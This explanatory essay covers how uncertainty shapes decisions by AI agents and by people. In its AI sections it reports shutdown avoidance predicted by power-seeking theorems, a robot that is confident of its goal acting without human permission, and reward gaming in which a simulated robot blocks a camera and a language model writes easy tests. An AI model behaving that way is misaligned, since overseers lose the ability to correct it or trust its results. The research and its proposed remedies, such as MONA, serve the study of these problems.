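*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that uses pessimism to avoid disasters its designers haven't thought of. The agent keeps a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

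For example, suppose an agent has three world-models and is comparing a new plan with a familiar one. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Probability | Reward from the new plan | Reward from the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The new plan has an average reward of 0.75, so a neutral agent would choose it. If β is 0.8, the pessimistic agent considers only models A and B. The new plan's worst result is then 0.7, so the pessimistic agent also chooses the new plan. If β is 0.95, the agent must also consider model C, in which the new plan earns nothing, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan.

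An agent like this might never try anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who could be a human, and let it defer to the mentor's choice of action at any step. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor's behaviour according to their probabilities. It defers if the mentor's reward in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin. It also defers if every available plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

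They prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause a given kind of event unless an act chosen by the mentor has already caused one.

The proof uses an imaginary world-model for each kind of event. This model matches the true world exactly until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can count against this model more than against the true one, so it keeps its share of the agent's belief. A sufficiently pessimistic agent must therefore always include it among the models it considers. In that model, causing the event leads to zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks its mentor. This partly addresses unawareness, because the designers don't have to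 describe the event or even think of it, though the agent's collection must include a world-model that can detect it.

But the guarantee requires extreme pessimism. The probability that the agent breaks a given precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is one in 100 and c is one in 1,000, keeping this risk below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the agent would begin its own choices with more belief in the true model.

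The agent can also be run only with very simple collections of models, and the proofs give no limit on how long it takes to match its mentor. The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent cautious enough never to cause a new kind of disaster might also leave a new kind of cure to its mentor.

A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

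### Do uncertain agents keep their options open?

Uncertainty might instead make a reward maximiser do more, by gathering resources and keeping its options open. Suppose a robot can either let its owner shut it down or enter a hall that leads to two rooms, and it will stay in whichever room it picks. Shutdown and the two rooms each have their own reward per step, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The robot cares only about its long-run average reward.

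If the robot doesn't know these rewards and can't learn them before it commits, each has an average of 1/2 and the robot has no reason to avoid shutdown. If it will learn the rewards of the two rooms when it reaches the hall, it can pick the better one, which has an average of 2/3. It should then avoid shutdown, again because of option value.

A robot that knows all the rewards in advance will go wherever the reward is highest. If a hall leads to two of the three places the robot could end up, someone who doesn't know the rewards should still expect it to enter the hall. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this observation into a theorem about a wide class of decision problems.

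The result concerns every way of shuffling a given set of rewards among states. For example, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to three end states, shutdown and two rooms, in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and a room gets it in the other four. More generally, suppose one act's possible long-run outcomes include a copy of another's, and no other act leads to any of these outcomes. Then the first act is best under at least as many shuffles as the second. This holds for any starting rewards, so it does not depend on anyone being uncertain about the agent's goal.

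This version of the theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. For such an agent, only where it ends up matters. With a lower discount factor, rewards along the way also count. Turner and colleagues have a second result that covers every discount factor, but it requires a much stricter symmetry between the two sets of options, which they admit is hard to satisfy.

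The robot example shows why the discount factor matters. Suppose the hall also has a random reward, which the robot collects for one step on its way to a room. If there are n rooms and the discount factor is γ, the chance that avoiding shutdown is best is

(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × n/(n + 1)

| Discount factor | 2 rooms | 9 rooms | 999 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% | 75% |
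| 0.9 | 65% | 86% | 95% |
| 1 | 67% | 90% | 99.9% |

An agent that counts only the next step's reward has no tendency to avoid shutdown, because it compares one random reward with another. So if designers shorten an agent's planning horizon because its long-run model is poor, they may also reduce its incentive to stay switched on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many possible goals, of the reward an agent could get from there onwards. In the example with two rooms, the hall has a power of 2/3 and shutdown has 1/2. Seeking power in this sense is not always best. They describe a choice in which one act leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of randomly chosen reward functions.

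The theorem covers only agents that behave optimally in problems with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. Real trained systems rarely behave optimally, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues also conjecture from their results, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality and extends the argument to any "retargetable" decision-maker, roughly one that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its reward function. Its prediction about trained systems holds only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

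### From useful to likely

Even if power would help most agents, it does not follow that they would pursue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this inference in his "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on how useful it would be, the downsides of pursuing it, the chance of success and the alternatives.

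Gallow therefore asks what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. In a one-off choice between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either. Among three or more acts, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance.

Uncertainty about an act's results can make an agent less likely to choose it, even if the agent is neutral about risk. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several outcomes. If the agent's liking for each outcome is random, strong likes and dislikes partly cancel in that average, so the act is less likely to be the best or the worst. Suppose two acts each have one certain outcome, a third has four equally likely outcomes, and the agent's liking for each outcome comes from the same normal distribution. Each certain act then has about a 36 per cent chance of being best, and the uncertain act has about a 28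 per cent chance. The effect is small, and it need not favour the agent's survival. Gallow notes that keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than switching it off.

Gallow finds two other biases, towards acts that preserve the agent's present desires and towards acts that give it more choices later. Another paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The bias towards later choices is close to what Turner's theorem describes, but having more choices is not the same as having more resources or controlling other people. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that a superintelligent agent would probably cause a catastrophe.

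Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also distinguishes what would help a goal from what an agent would pursue, and stresses that agents have more than one goal. His example is that he would find extra money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that artificial agents would permanently disempower humanity therefore requires showing that they would want power enough to accept that consequence, not just that they would find power useful.

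Thorstad tests the counting argument with an imaginary place called Dreamland. The designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. In the robot example, Dreamland might have 9,990 states, compared with 999 rooms. If all the rewards were random, the best state would be in Dreamland about 91 per cent of the time, so most agents should go there voluntarily. If that prediction is right, shutdown avoidance is easy to fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one number of sheep and another, then counting states is a poor guide to whether agents will avoid shutdown.

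The objection is serious for anyone who treats the count as a probability, because the real world is not divided into states of equal importance. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking.

Thorstad doubts this for systems that have learned a lot about human values. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused, giving moral reasons. But a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do after training that strongly rewarded it for results. The shuffling argument doesn't settle that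 question either, because it doesn't cover how training shapes an agent's goals.

### Uncertainty about the goal itself

An agent may be unsure what it ought to want, as well as how to get it, and this can make it more willing to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that is trying to do what a human wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can immediately take the action it is considering, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

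Suppose the act is worth +4 to the human with probability 0.6 and −4 otherwise. The human knows which, but the robot doesn't.

| The robot's choice | Expected value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 |

The robot should let the human decide, because she will stop it only when the act would be bad for her. It gains 1.6 by doing so, the value of learning the truth before choosing, as in the council's decision about the marsh. The robot doesn't need to be risk-averse, since simply maximising the human's expected utility would lead to the same choice.

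A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason to wait for the human's decision. Suppose it has a fixed reward of its own, the act brings an average of 0.8 units of that reward, and being switched off brings nothing. The robot learns nothing about this reward from the human's decision. If there is a 40 per cent chance that she will switch it off, waiting brings an average of only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 units, so the robot does better by acting at once. It could be extremely uncertain about how the act will turn out and still have no reason to wait, because the human's choice would not help it get more reward.

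Even a robot that is unsure of its goal stops deferring if the human makes too many mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability h, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − h) − 0.4 × 4 × h = 2.4 − 4h

which is more than 0.8 only if h is below 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the problem for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

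The robot also defers less as it becomes more confident. If it thinks the act is good with probability p, and p is above 1/2, it should wait for the human only if her error rate h is less than 1 − p. That limit is 40 per cent when p is 0.6, but only 1 per cent when p is 0.99. A robot that has learned nearly everything it can about the human's wishes may therefore act without her permission.

This can do harm if the robot starts with a mistaken picture of what people value, because it could become confident of the wrong thing. Ryan Carey raises this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), arguing that programming errors can remove the robot's incentive to accept shutdown. In that case, the robot no longer doubts its goal when people most need it to listen.

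The example also assumed that the human knew whether the act was good. A human who cannot see what the robot sees may stop a good act or permit a bad one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this problem. Any delay is also a reason not to wait for the human, and a robot steering a car away from a pedestrian has no time to ask.

### Does an unpredictable world make reward gaming unavoidable?

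Reward gaming means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as hiding a mess when the reward is for a room that looks clean. One argument holds that the limits of prediction make this practically unavoidable:

1. Complex systems are predictable only for a limited time.
2. When a long-range forecast fails, it is often impossible to tell whether someone measured badly or left out an important variable.
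3. So designers can't know everything that a reward function for a long-term goal should include.
4. An agent trained by reward cares only about what the reward function includes.
5. So it will eventually find a way to earn reward that neglects something the designers care about.

Designers can say what result they want without being able to forecast it. For example, a thermostat's owner can set it to 20 degrees without knowing how warm the room will be next month. Even with perfect forecasts, people would still struggle to write down everything they care about.

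Defenders of the argument can answer that a thermostat has an unusually simple goal. Predicting the future may be necessary for specifying a complicated goal, even if it isn't sufficient. For example, an automated trader told to maximise profit could find harmful strategies that nobody foresaw, because markets are too complex to predict.

This answer shows that unpredictability can make gaming harder to prevent, but not that gaming is inevitable. Unpredictability matters most when designers can't wait for the result they care about. A company that wants to be thriving in 30 years has to reward its managers for something it can measure now, such as this year's profits, and it can't foresee every way profits and long-term health might diverge. If designers can observe the result soon and judge it well, they have much less need for a substitute measure. Unpredictability also limits the agent,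 which needs foresight to game its reward through a long series of steps.

Pessimism might also discourage an agent from gaming its reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. Its observations so far fit two world-models, one in which the reward is whatever number someone enters and one in which it is how satisfied the operators are. A neutral agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent would judge the takeover by the second model, in which the operators would presumably be unhappy and the reward low. They present this as an informal argument.

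Another approach deliberately limits how far ahead an agent learns to seek reward. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, so training reinforces any sequence of steps that ends in high reward. MONA credits a step only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in the future. The agent therefore gains nothing from later rewards that the overseer didn't expect.

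In one test of MONA, a simulated robot was supposed to push a single box into a hole. A camera would end the task when it detected a box going in, but the robot earned reward for every box. With ordinary training, the robot learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, so the robot learns to do it only if it gets credit for what happens later. Under MONA, the overseer had no reason to approve of that step, and the robot pushed in one box as intended.

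A similar pattern appeared when a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training encouraged the model to write easy tests, because it earned more reward later if its program passed them. Under MONA, its reward for the tests depended on how good they looked when it wrote them, so it no longer gained reward by making them easy.

MONA does not stop an agent from gaming its reward in a single step, for example by writing something that merely looks good to the overseer. It also keeps the agent from learning long-term plans that would work but that the overseer can't recognise as promising. If the overseer starts to approve of steps because similar steps led to high reward in the past, training can again teach the agent to game its reward over many steps.

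## How do people act when they doubt the future?

People often become more cautious when the future is less certain, although uncertainty alone wouldn't have this effect on a neutral reward maximiser. They may stop trying after a run of failures, or pay to postpone a choice they would make the same way whatever happened. Some of this behaviour is a mistake under expected utility theory, but some is more reasonable than it looks.

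### Giving up

The best-known evidence on giving up comes from experiments on dogs by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier in the 1960s. Some dogs received electric shocks they could stop, while others received shocks they had no way to stop. The researchers later shocked the dogs in a different place, where they could escape by jumping to safety. The dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks often did not try to escape and waited for the shock to end. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness.

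The difference could have arisen because the second group suffered more, so the researchers paired the animals. *Basomedial amygdala activity in mice reflects specific and general aversion uncontrollability* describes how each shock to the animal without control lasts as long as its partner takes to escape. The two therefore suffer equally and differ only in whether they can control the shock.

Later experiments found the same effect in mice, rats, fish and people. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes one in which some people could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while for others the button did nothing. When the participants later faced a noise they could stop, those whose button had not worked did not try to stop it, while people in the other groups did.

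According to the original explanation, the animals had learned that their actions did not affect what happened to them, so they had no reason to act.

Such a belief would usually go beyond the evidence. Suppose a woman is trying to stop a noise by pressing a button. She starts out thinking every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and then presses it 20 times without success. She should now think the next press has a 1 in 22 chance of working. If stopping the noise is worth 50 times the effort of a press, she should keep trying until she has failed nearly 50 times. Her failures are also weak evidence about whether a different button in a different room would work.

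In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the neuroscience behind the new one. Prolonged pain or distress is enough to produce passivity, because it strongly activates certain cells in the brainstem. If the animal has control, circuits at the front of the brain detect this and dampen the response. So the animals with control learned that they had it, while the others became passive without having to learn that they were helpless.

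The original comparison couldn't show which explanation was right, because both predict that animals with control will later do better. Animals that have not been through the shocks do try to escape, so passivity seems to be the default response to prolonged distress rather than to life in general. Some summaries of the new account claim more than this evidence supports. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, for example, describes people and animals as expecting by default to have no control.

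These experiments partly support the idea that people act only when they believe they have influence. Experiencing control seems to get them acting again. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli*, people who had repeatedly heard tones they couldn't control made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant one, but their efforts recovered once they had control in another new setting. However, if distress can cause passivity directly, people may do nothing even if they haven't concluded that acting is useless. The experiments also concern immediate discomfort, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to doubts about the distant future.

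### Paying to postpone a choice

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir studied a different kind of inaction in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and been offered a very cheap holiday in Hawaii, with the offer expiring the next day. The students could buy the holiday, turn it down, or pay a non-refundable $5 to extend the offer by a day.

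One group imagined that they had passed the exam, another that they had failed, and a third that they would not know the result until the extra day. Students in the first two groups tended to buy the holiday, while those who didn't know their result tended to pay the $5 and wait.

Paying to wait is a mistake for a student who would buy the holiday either way. Suppose the holiday would be worth $150 more than its price as a celebration and $50 more as a consolation. If she thinks she has an even chance of having passed, buying now has an expected gain of $100. Paying $5 to wait reduces that to $95, because she will buy the holiday anyway. Waiting therefore violates the sure-thing principle, because she should buy the holiday whether she passed or failed.

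Tversky and Shafir thought the students lacked a clear reason to buy. A student who has passed can buy the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can buy it to recover, but a student who doesn't know her result has neither reason. They suggested that people are often reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. In support, they found that people obeyed the principle once aware of their preference for each result.

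The results may have another explanation, because different students answered each version. Suppose that out of every 100 students, 30 would buy the holiday only if they passed, 30 only if they failed, 30 in either case and 10 in neither. Then 60 per cent would buy if they knew they had passed, and the same share would buy if they knew they had failed. But 60 per cent of those who didn't know their result would have a reason to wait, since it would change their decision. Most students could therefore buy when they know the result and wait when they don't, without anyone making a mistake.

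Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, tested this by also asking the same people to answer every version. Their study had 890 online participants and included a second problem from the original research, about whether to accept a gamble after winning an earlier one, losing it or not knowing its result. The table shows how strongly people's choices depended on what they knew, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1.

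| Problem | Original study | Replication | 95% confidence interval in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Gamble | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.20 |

The holiday result replicated well, but the gamble result did not. Results were very similar when the same people answered every version, which makes it harder to explain the holiday result as a difference between groups. The similarity also raises a question about Tversky and Shafir's explanation, because people who answered every version had to consider both exam results, which should have made it easier to see that waiting was pointless. The order of the questions may matter here.

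All these choices were hypothetical, and postponing the decision would have cost only $5. The study is good evidence that irrelevant uncertainty can delay people, but not that it would stop them from doing something important.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

Other delays require people to trust a promise. In the marshmallow task, an adult offers a child one marshmallow now, or two if the child waits until the adult returns. Psychologists long treated the time a child waits as a measure of self-control. *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) tested whether it also depends on how reliable the child thinks the adult is.

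The researchers randomly divided 28 children, aged from three and a half to nearly six, into two groups of 14. Each child began with an art project. One researcher offered some worn crayons but said she could fetch better supplies if the child waited. She had sealed the crayon jar so tightly that every child waited. After two and a half minutes, she brought one group the new supplies but apologised to the other group and said there weren't any. She then did the same with a small sticker and a promise of better ones.

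Next came the marshmallow. The researcher left the room for 15 minutes, or until the child took a taste.

| | Reliable adult | Unreliable adult |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 12 minutes 2 seconds | 3 minutes 2 seconds |
| Children who waited the full 15 minutes | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In earlier studies, children of similar ages who had no such evidence about the adult waited about six minutes. The true difference between the groups may be larger than the table shows, because some of the children with the reliable adult might have waited longer than 15 minutes.

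The children's choice fits the rule from the earlier patient and doctor example, with the discomfort of waiting in place of the doctor's fee. A child who thinks the adult has no more marshmallows expects to get only one whether or not she waits, so she may as well eat it now. If she fears that someone will take it away, she has even more reason to eat it now.

The broken promises might instead have put the children in a bad mood. Kidd and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the children smiled and fidgeted at the start of the wait and how contented they looked. They found no systematic difference between the groups. They don't deny that self-control matters too. With only 14 children in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The study also shows the influence of one adult's recent behaviour rather than of a child's general view of the world.

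Giving up partway through can also be reasonable. Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable made this argument about rewards that arrive at an uncertain time, as Medical Xpress reported in *Quitting marshmallow test can be a rational decision* (2013). Suppose a second marshmallow is worth 30 units to a child, each minute of waiting subtracts 1 unit, and she thinks the adult is equally likely to return after 5 minutes or after an hour. She should wait 5 minutes, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10 units. If the adult hasn't come by then, waiting another 55 minutes would subtract 55 units, which is more than the marshmallow is worth. She should therefore stop waiting, and she could have planned to do so from the beginning.

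### When the risk of losing a reward is unknown

Adults also behave in ways that look impatient or inconsistent. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes the psychologist George Ainslie's finding that many people would choose $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not choose $50 in three months over $100 in nine. The wait for the extra $50 is six months in both cases, so someone with a constant discount factor would make the same choice each time.

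Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this pattern can be reasonable if people don't know how likely promised rewards are to disappear. Suppose a promise fails at a constant rate λ per month, known as its hazard rate. The chance that it is still good after t months is

e^(−λt)

Someone who cares only about the average reward should multiply the value of the promise by this number. If λ is known, this is ordinary discounting.

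Now suppose that λ could be anything above zero, and that its probability density is

(1/k) · e^(−λ/k)

This is an exponential distribution with an average of k. It makes low hazard rates more likely than high ones. To find the overall chance that the promise lasts t months, average the chance of survival over all the possible rates:

∫ (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) · ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

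where both integrals run from zero to infinity. The value of the promise therefore falls as 1/(1 + kt), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. It falls more slowly than ordinary discounting over long periods because a promise that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard rate. After t months, the average rate has dropped from k to k/(1 + kt).

The table shows the difference when k is 0.25 per month.

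| Months | Chance of survival if the rate is known to be 0.25 | Chance of survival if the rate is unknown and averages 0.25 | Average rate for a promise that has survived this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 22% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 12 | 5% | 25% | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.2% | 14% | 0.04 |

Someone with these beliefs would value $100 in six months at $40, so she should take $50 now. But she would value $50 in three months at about $29 and $100 in nine months at about $31, so she should choose the $100. Her choices match Ainslie's finding, although she is only maximising her expected reward.

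The shape of a person's discount curve depends on what she believes about the hazard rate. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a more general formula in which the curve approaches ordinary discounting as uncertainty about the rate shrinks.

### What Sozou's result leaves unexplained

People sometimes change their minds as a reward gets closer. In January, for example, they put money aside for Christmas, and then they spend it in the summer. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that Sozou's model predicts the opposite.

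If three months pass and both promises are still good, the woman who chose $100 in nine months over $50 in three should be more willing to wait than before. The average hazard rate has by then fallen from 0.25 to about 0.14, so she should value the $100, now six months away, at about $54. Sozou's model can explain why people treat two separate offers differently, but not why they go back on a decision, as she would if she took the $50.

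Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They describe a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and a flock of crows might eat the fruit first.

Suppose raspberries are worth 100 and will be ripe by day 5, while blackberries are worth 125 and will be ripe by day 10. Each crop has an 8 per cent chance of ripening early on each day before then, and crows arrive at a rate of 0.1 per day. At first, the blackberries have an expected value of about 72 and the raspberries about 68, so the bird should watch the blackberries. If four days pass and neither crop has ripened or disappeared, the expected value is about 91 for the raspberries and 87 for the blackberries. The bird should then switch to the raspberries, because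 much of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance is now smaller.

In this case, changing one's mind is a good response to new information. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution may have given animals and people an urge to switch that serves them well in typical situations but can mislead them in unusual ones. Christmas always comes on the same day, so waiting for it provides no new information. People who know they will be tempted to spend their Christmas savings early can put the money in an account they can't open until December.

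People's doubts may also be too weak to explain Ainslie's pattern. Sozou's formula produces that pattern only if k, the average hazard rate, is between 1/6 and 1/3 per month. A rate that high would make most promises fail within a year, which seems too pessimistic for a payment from a university. Adding the risk of dying before the reward arrives doesn't make up the difference, since Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in people and animals.

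Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's idea on 31 students in Tokyo. The students made hypothetical choices between smaller amounts immediately and 1,000 yen after a delay of one week to 25 years. They then estimated their chance of receiving the delayed money.

In a study by Takahashi and colleagues, students' estimates of the chance that a delayed reward would arrive fell hyperbolically with the delay, as Sozou had assumed, and students whose estimates fell faster tended to discount delayed rewards more. But how much a student discounted a reward for being less likely to arrive did not significantly predict how much the student discounted for delay. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that distrust of the future doesn't fully explain impatience. The study was small, and the students may have chosen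 their probabilities partly to justify the choices they had just made.

People may also take money early because they need it. Tannira and Bettencourt show that someone who has barely enough to live on can look extremely impatient in an experiment, even if she cares about the future as much as anyone else. She can hardly afford to wait, even if she trusts that the later payment will come.

### Avoiding unknown odds

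In Sozou's model, people have a probability for every hazard rate. Daniel Ellsberg studied choices where they may have no such probabilities. In one example, two urns each contain 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person picks an urn, bets on a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people prefer the urn with known odds whichever colour they bet on, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

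Avoiding the second urn seems unnecessary, because you can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to name. Your chance of winning is then one half, whatever the urn contains. The ambiguity is harder to remove this way in another of Ellsberg's problems, where an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black and yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red ball (30) | Black ball (0 to 60) | Yellow ball (the rest of the 60) |
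|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both choices, because the first makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red.

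The two choices together also violate the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet you take, so yellow should make no difference. Without yellow, both choices are between red and black, and someone who prefers red in one should prefer it in the other.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described people's behaviour as deliberate and orderly rather than simply confused, and argued that many reasonable people don't want to follow the principle in such cases. In his view, they act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, though they don't expect it to happen.

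A simple rule of this kind gives a weight of 3/4 to the best estimate of the chance of winning and 1/4 to the lowest possible chance. With 30 black balls as the best estimate, the four bets have these scores:

| Bet | Best estimate | Lowest possible chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Black | 33.3% | 0% | 25% |
| Red or yellow | 66.7% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| Black or yellow | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

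The rule ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", which matches many people's choices. It is a milder form of the worst-case planning that some economists have recommended to central banks.

### Does ambiguity make people stay where they are?

Ambiguity aversion could make people keep what they have, since they usually know more about it than about the alternatives. Suppose a patient's present medicine helps 50 per cent of people like her. A new one probably helps 55 per cent, but it could help as few as 30 per cent. Under the same rule, the new medicine scores 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 30 = 48.75, so she should stay with the old one. If a trial showed that the new medicine helps at least 45 per cent, without changing the best estimate, its score would rise to 52.5 and she should switch. She therefore has a reason to wait if such a trial is under way.

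But people may keep what they have for reasons other than avoiding ambiguity. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described a general preference for existing arrangements, which they called status quo bias. Xiao, Lam and colleagues later re-examined it in a replication. Someone might have this bias even when she knows the odds of every option. The holiday study also doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because a student could delay her choice even if she knew how likely she was to have passed.

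An experiment could separate the two explanations only if the existing option were the ambiguous one. Status quo bias would then favour keeping it, while ambiguity aversion would favour giving it up. The same conflict can arise outside the laboratory. A family may hear experts disagree about whether their riverside house has a 1 or 10 per cent chance of flooding each year. If they could move to a similar house where the chance is known to be 5 per cent, their dislike of unknown odds would be a reason to leave.

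## How does human doubt differ from the uncertainty an artificial system models?

A person in doubt has not settled what to believe and usually finds this uncomfortable. In 1877 the philosopher Charles Peirce wrote that people try to escape this unease by inquiring until they reach a belief. An artificial system's uncertainty is a number or a set of numbers, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain. People have proposed that the two also differ in what they can be about, how they lead to action, how well they track the truth and where the foresight behind them comes from.

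### How machines represent uncertainty

The simplest way for an artificial system to represent uncertainty is to assign a probability to each possible outcome. But a probability of 0.5 can rest on thousands of observations or on none, and the number alone doesn't show which. One remedy, used in Chua and colleagues' robot planner, is to train several models separately and measure how much they disagree.

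Suppose five models each estimate the chance that a pump will last another year. An event with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) across the models measures the uncertainty that comes from chance, and the variance of their estimates measures how much the models disagree.

| Estimates from the five models | Average estimate | Variance from chance | Variance from disagreement |
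|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The total is 0.25 in both rows, but more data would probably help only in the second. Disagreement among the models does not reveal a mistake they all share. If the manufacturer has since changed a part, all five could agree and still be wrong.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of each answer's token serves as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer, though it often needs correcting. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that they had to divide the scores behind GPT-4o's probabilities by 4.1 to match its confidence to its accuracy. If the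 model scores one of two answers 8 points above the other, its uncorrected confidence in that answer is 1/(1 + e^(−8)), or 99.97 per cent. Dividing the 8 points by 4.1 reduces this to about 88 per cent.

In longer answers, token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, because there are many ways to say the same thing. Users can instead ask the same question several times and see how much the answers vary, or ask the model how confident it is. The model's stated confidence is itself generated text, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may partly reflect how the user phrased the request. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that most research on confidence stated in words overlooks the subtleties of how people express doubt.

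### Are there futures without probabilities?

Some economists have held that no number can represent some kinds of doubt. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. An insurer can count how often similar houses burn down, but someone launching a new kind of business has no similar cases to count. In a 1937 article, John Maynard Keynes likewise argued that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. People still had to act, and he thought they managed by assuming that the present would continue or by copying one another.

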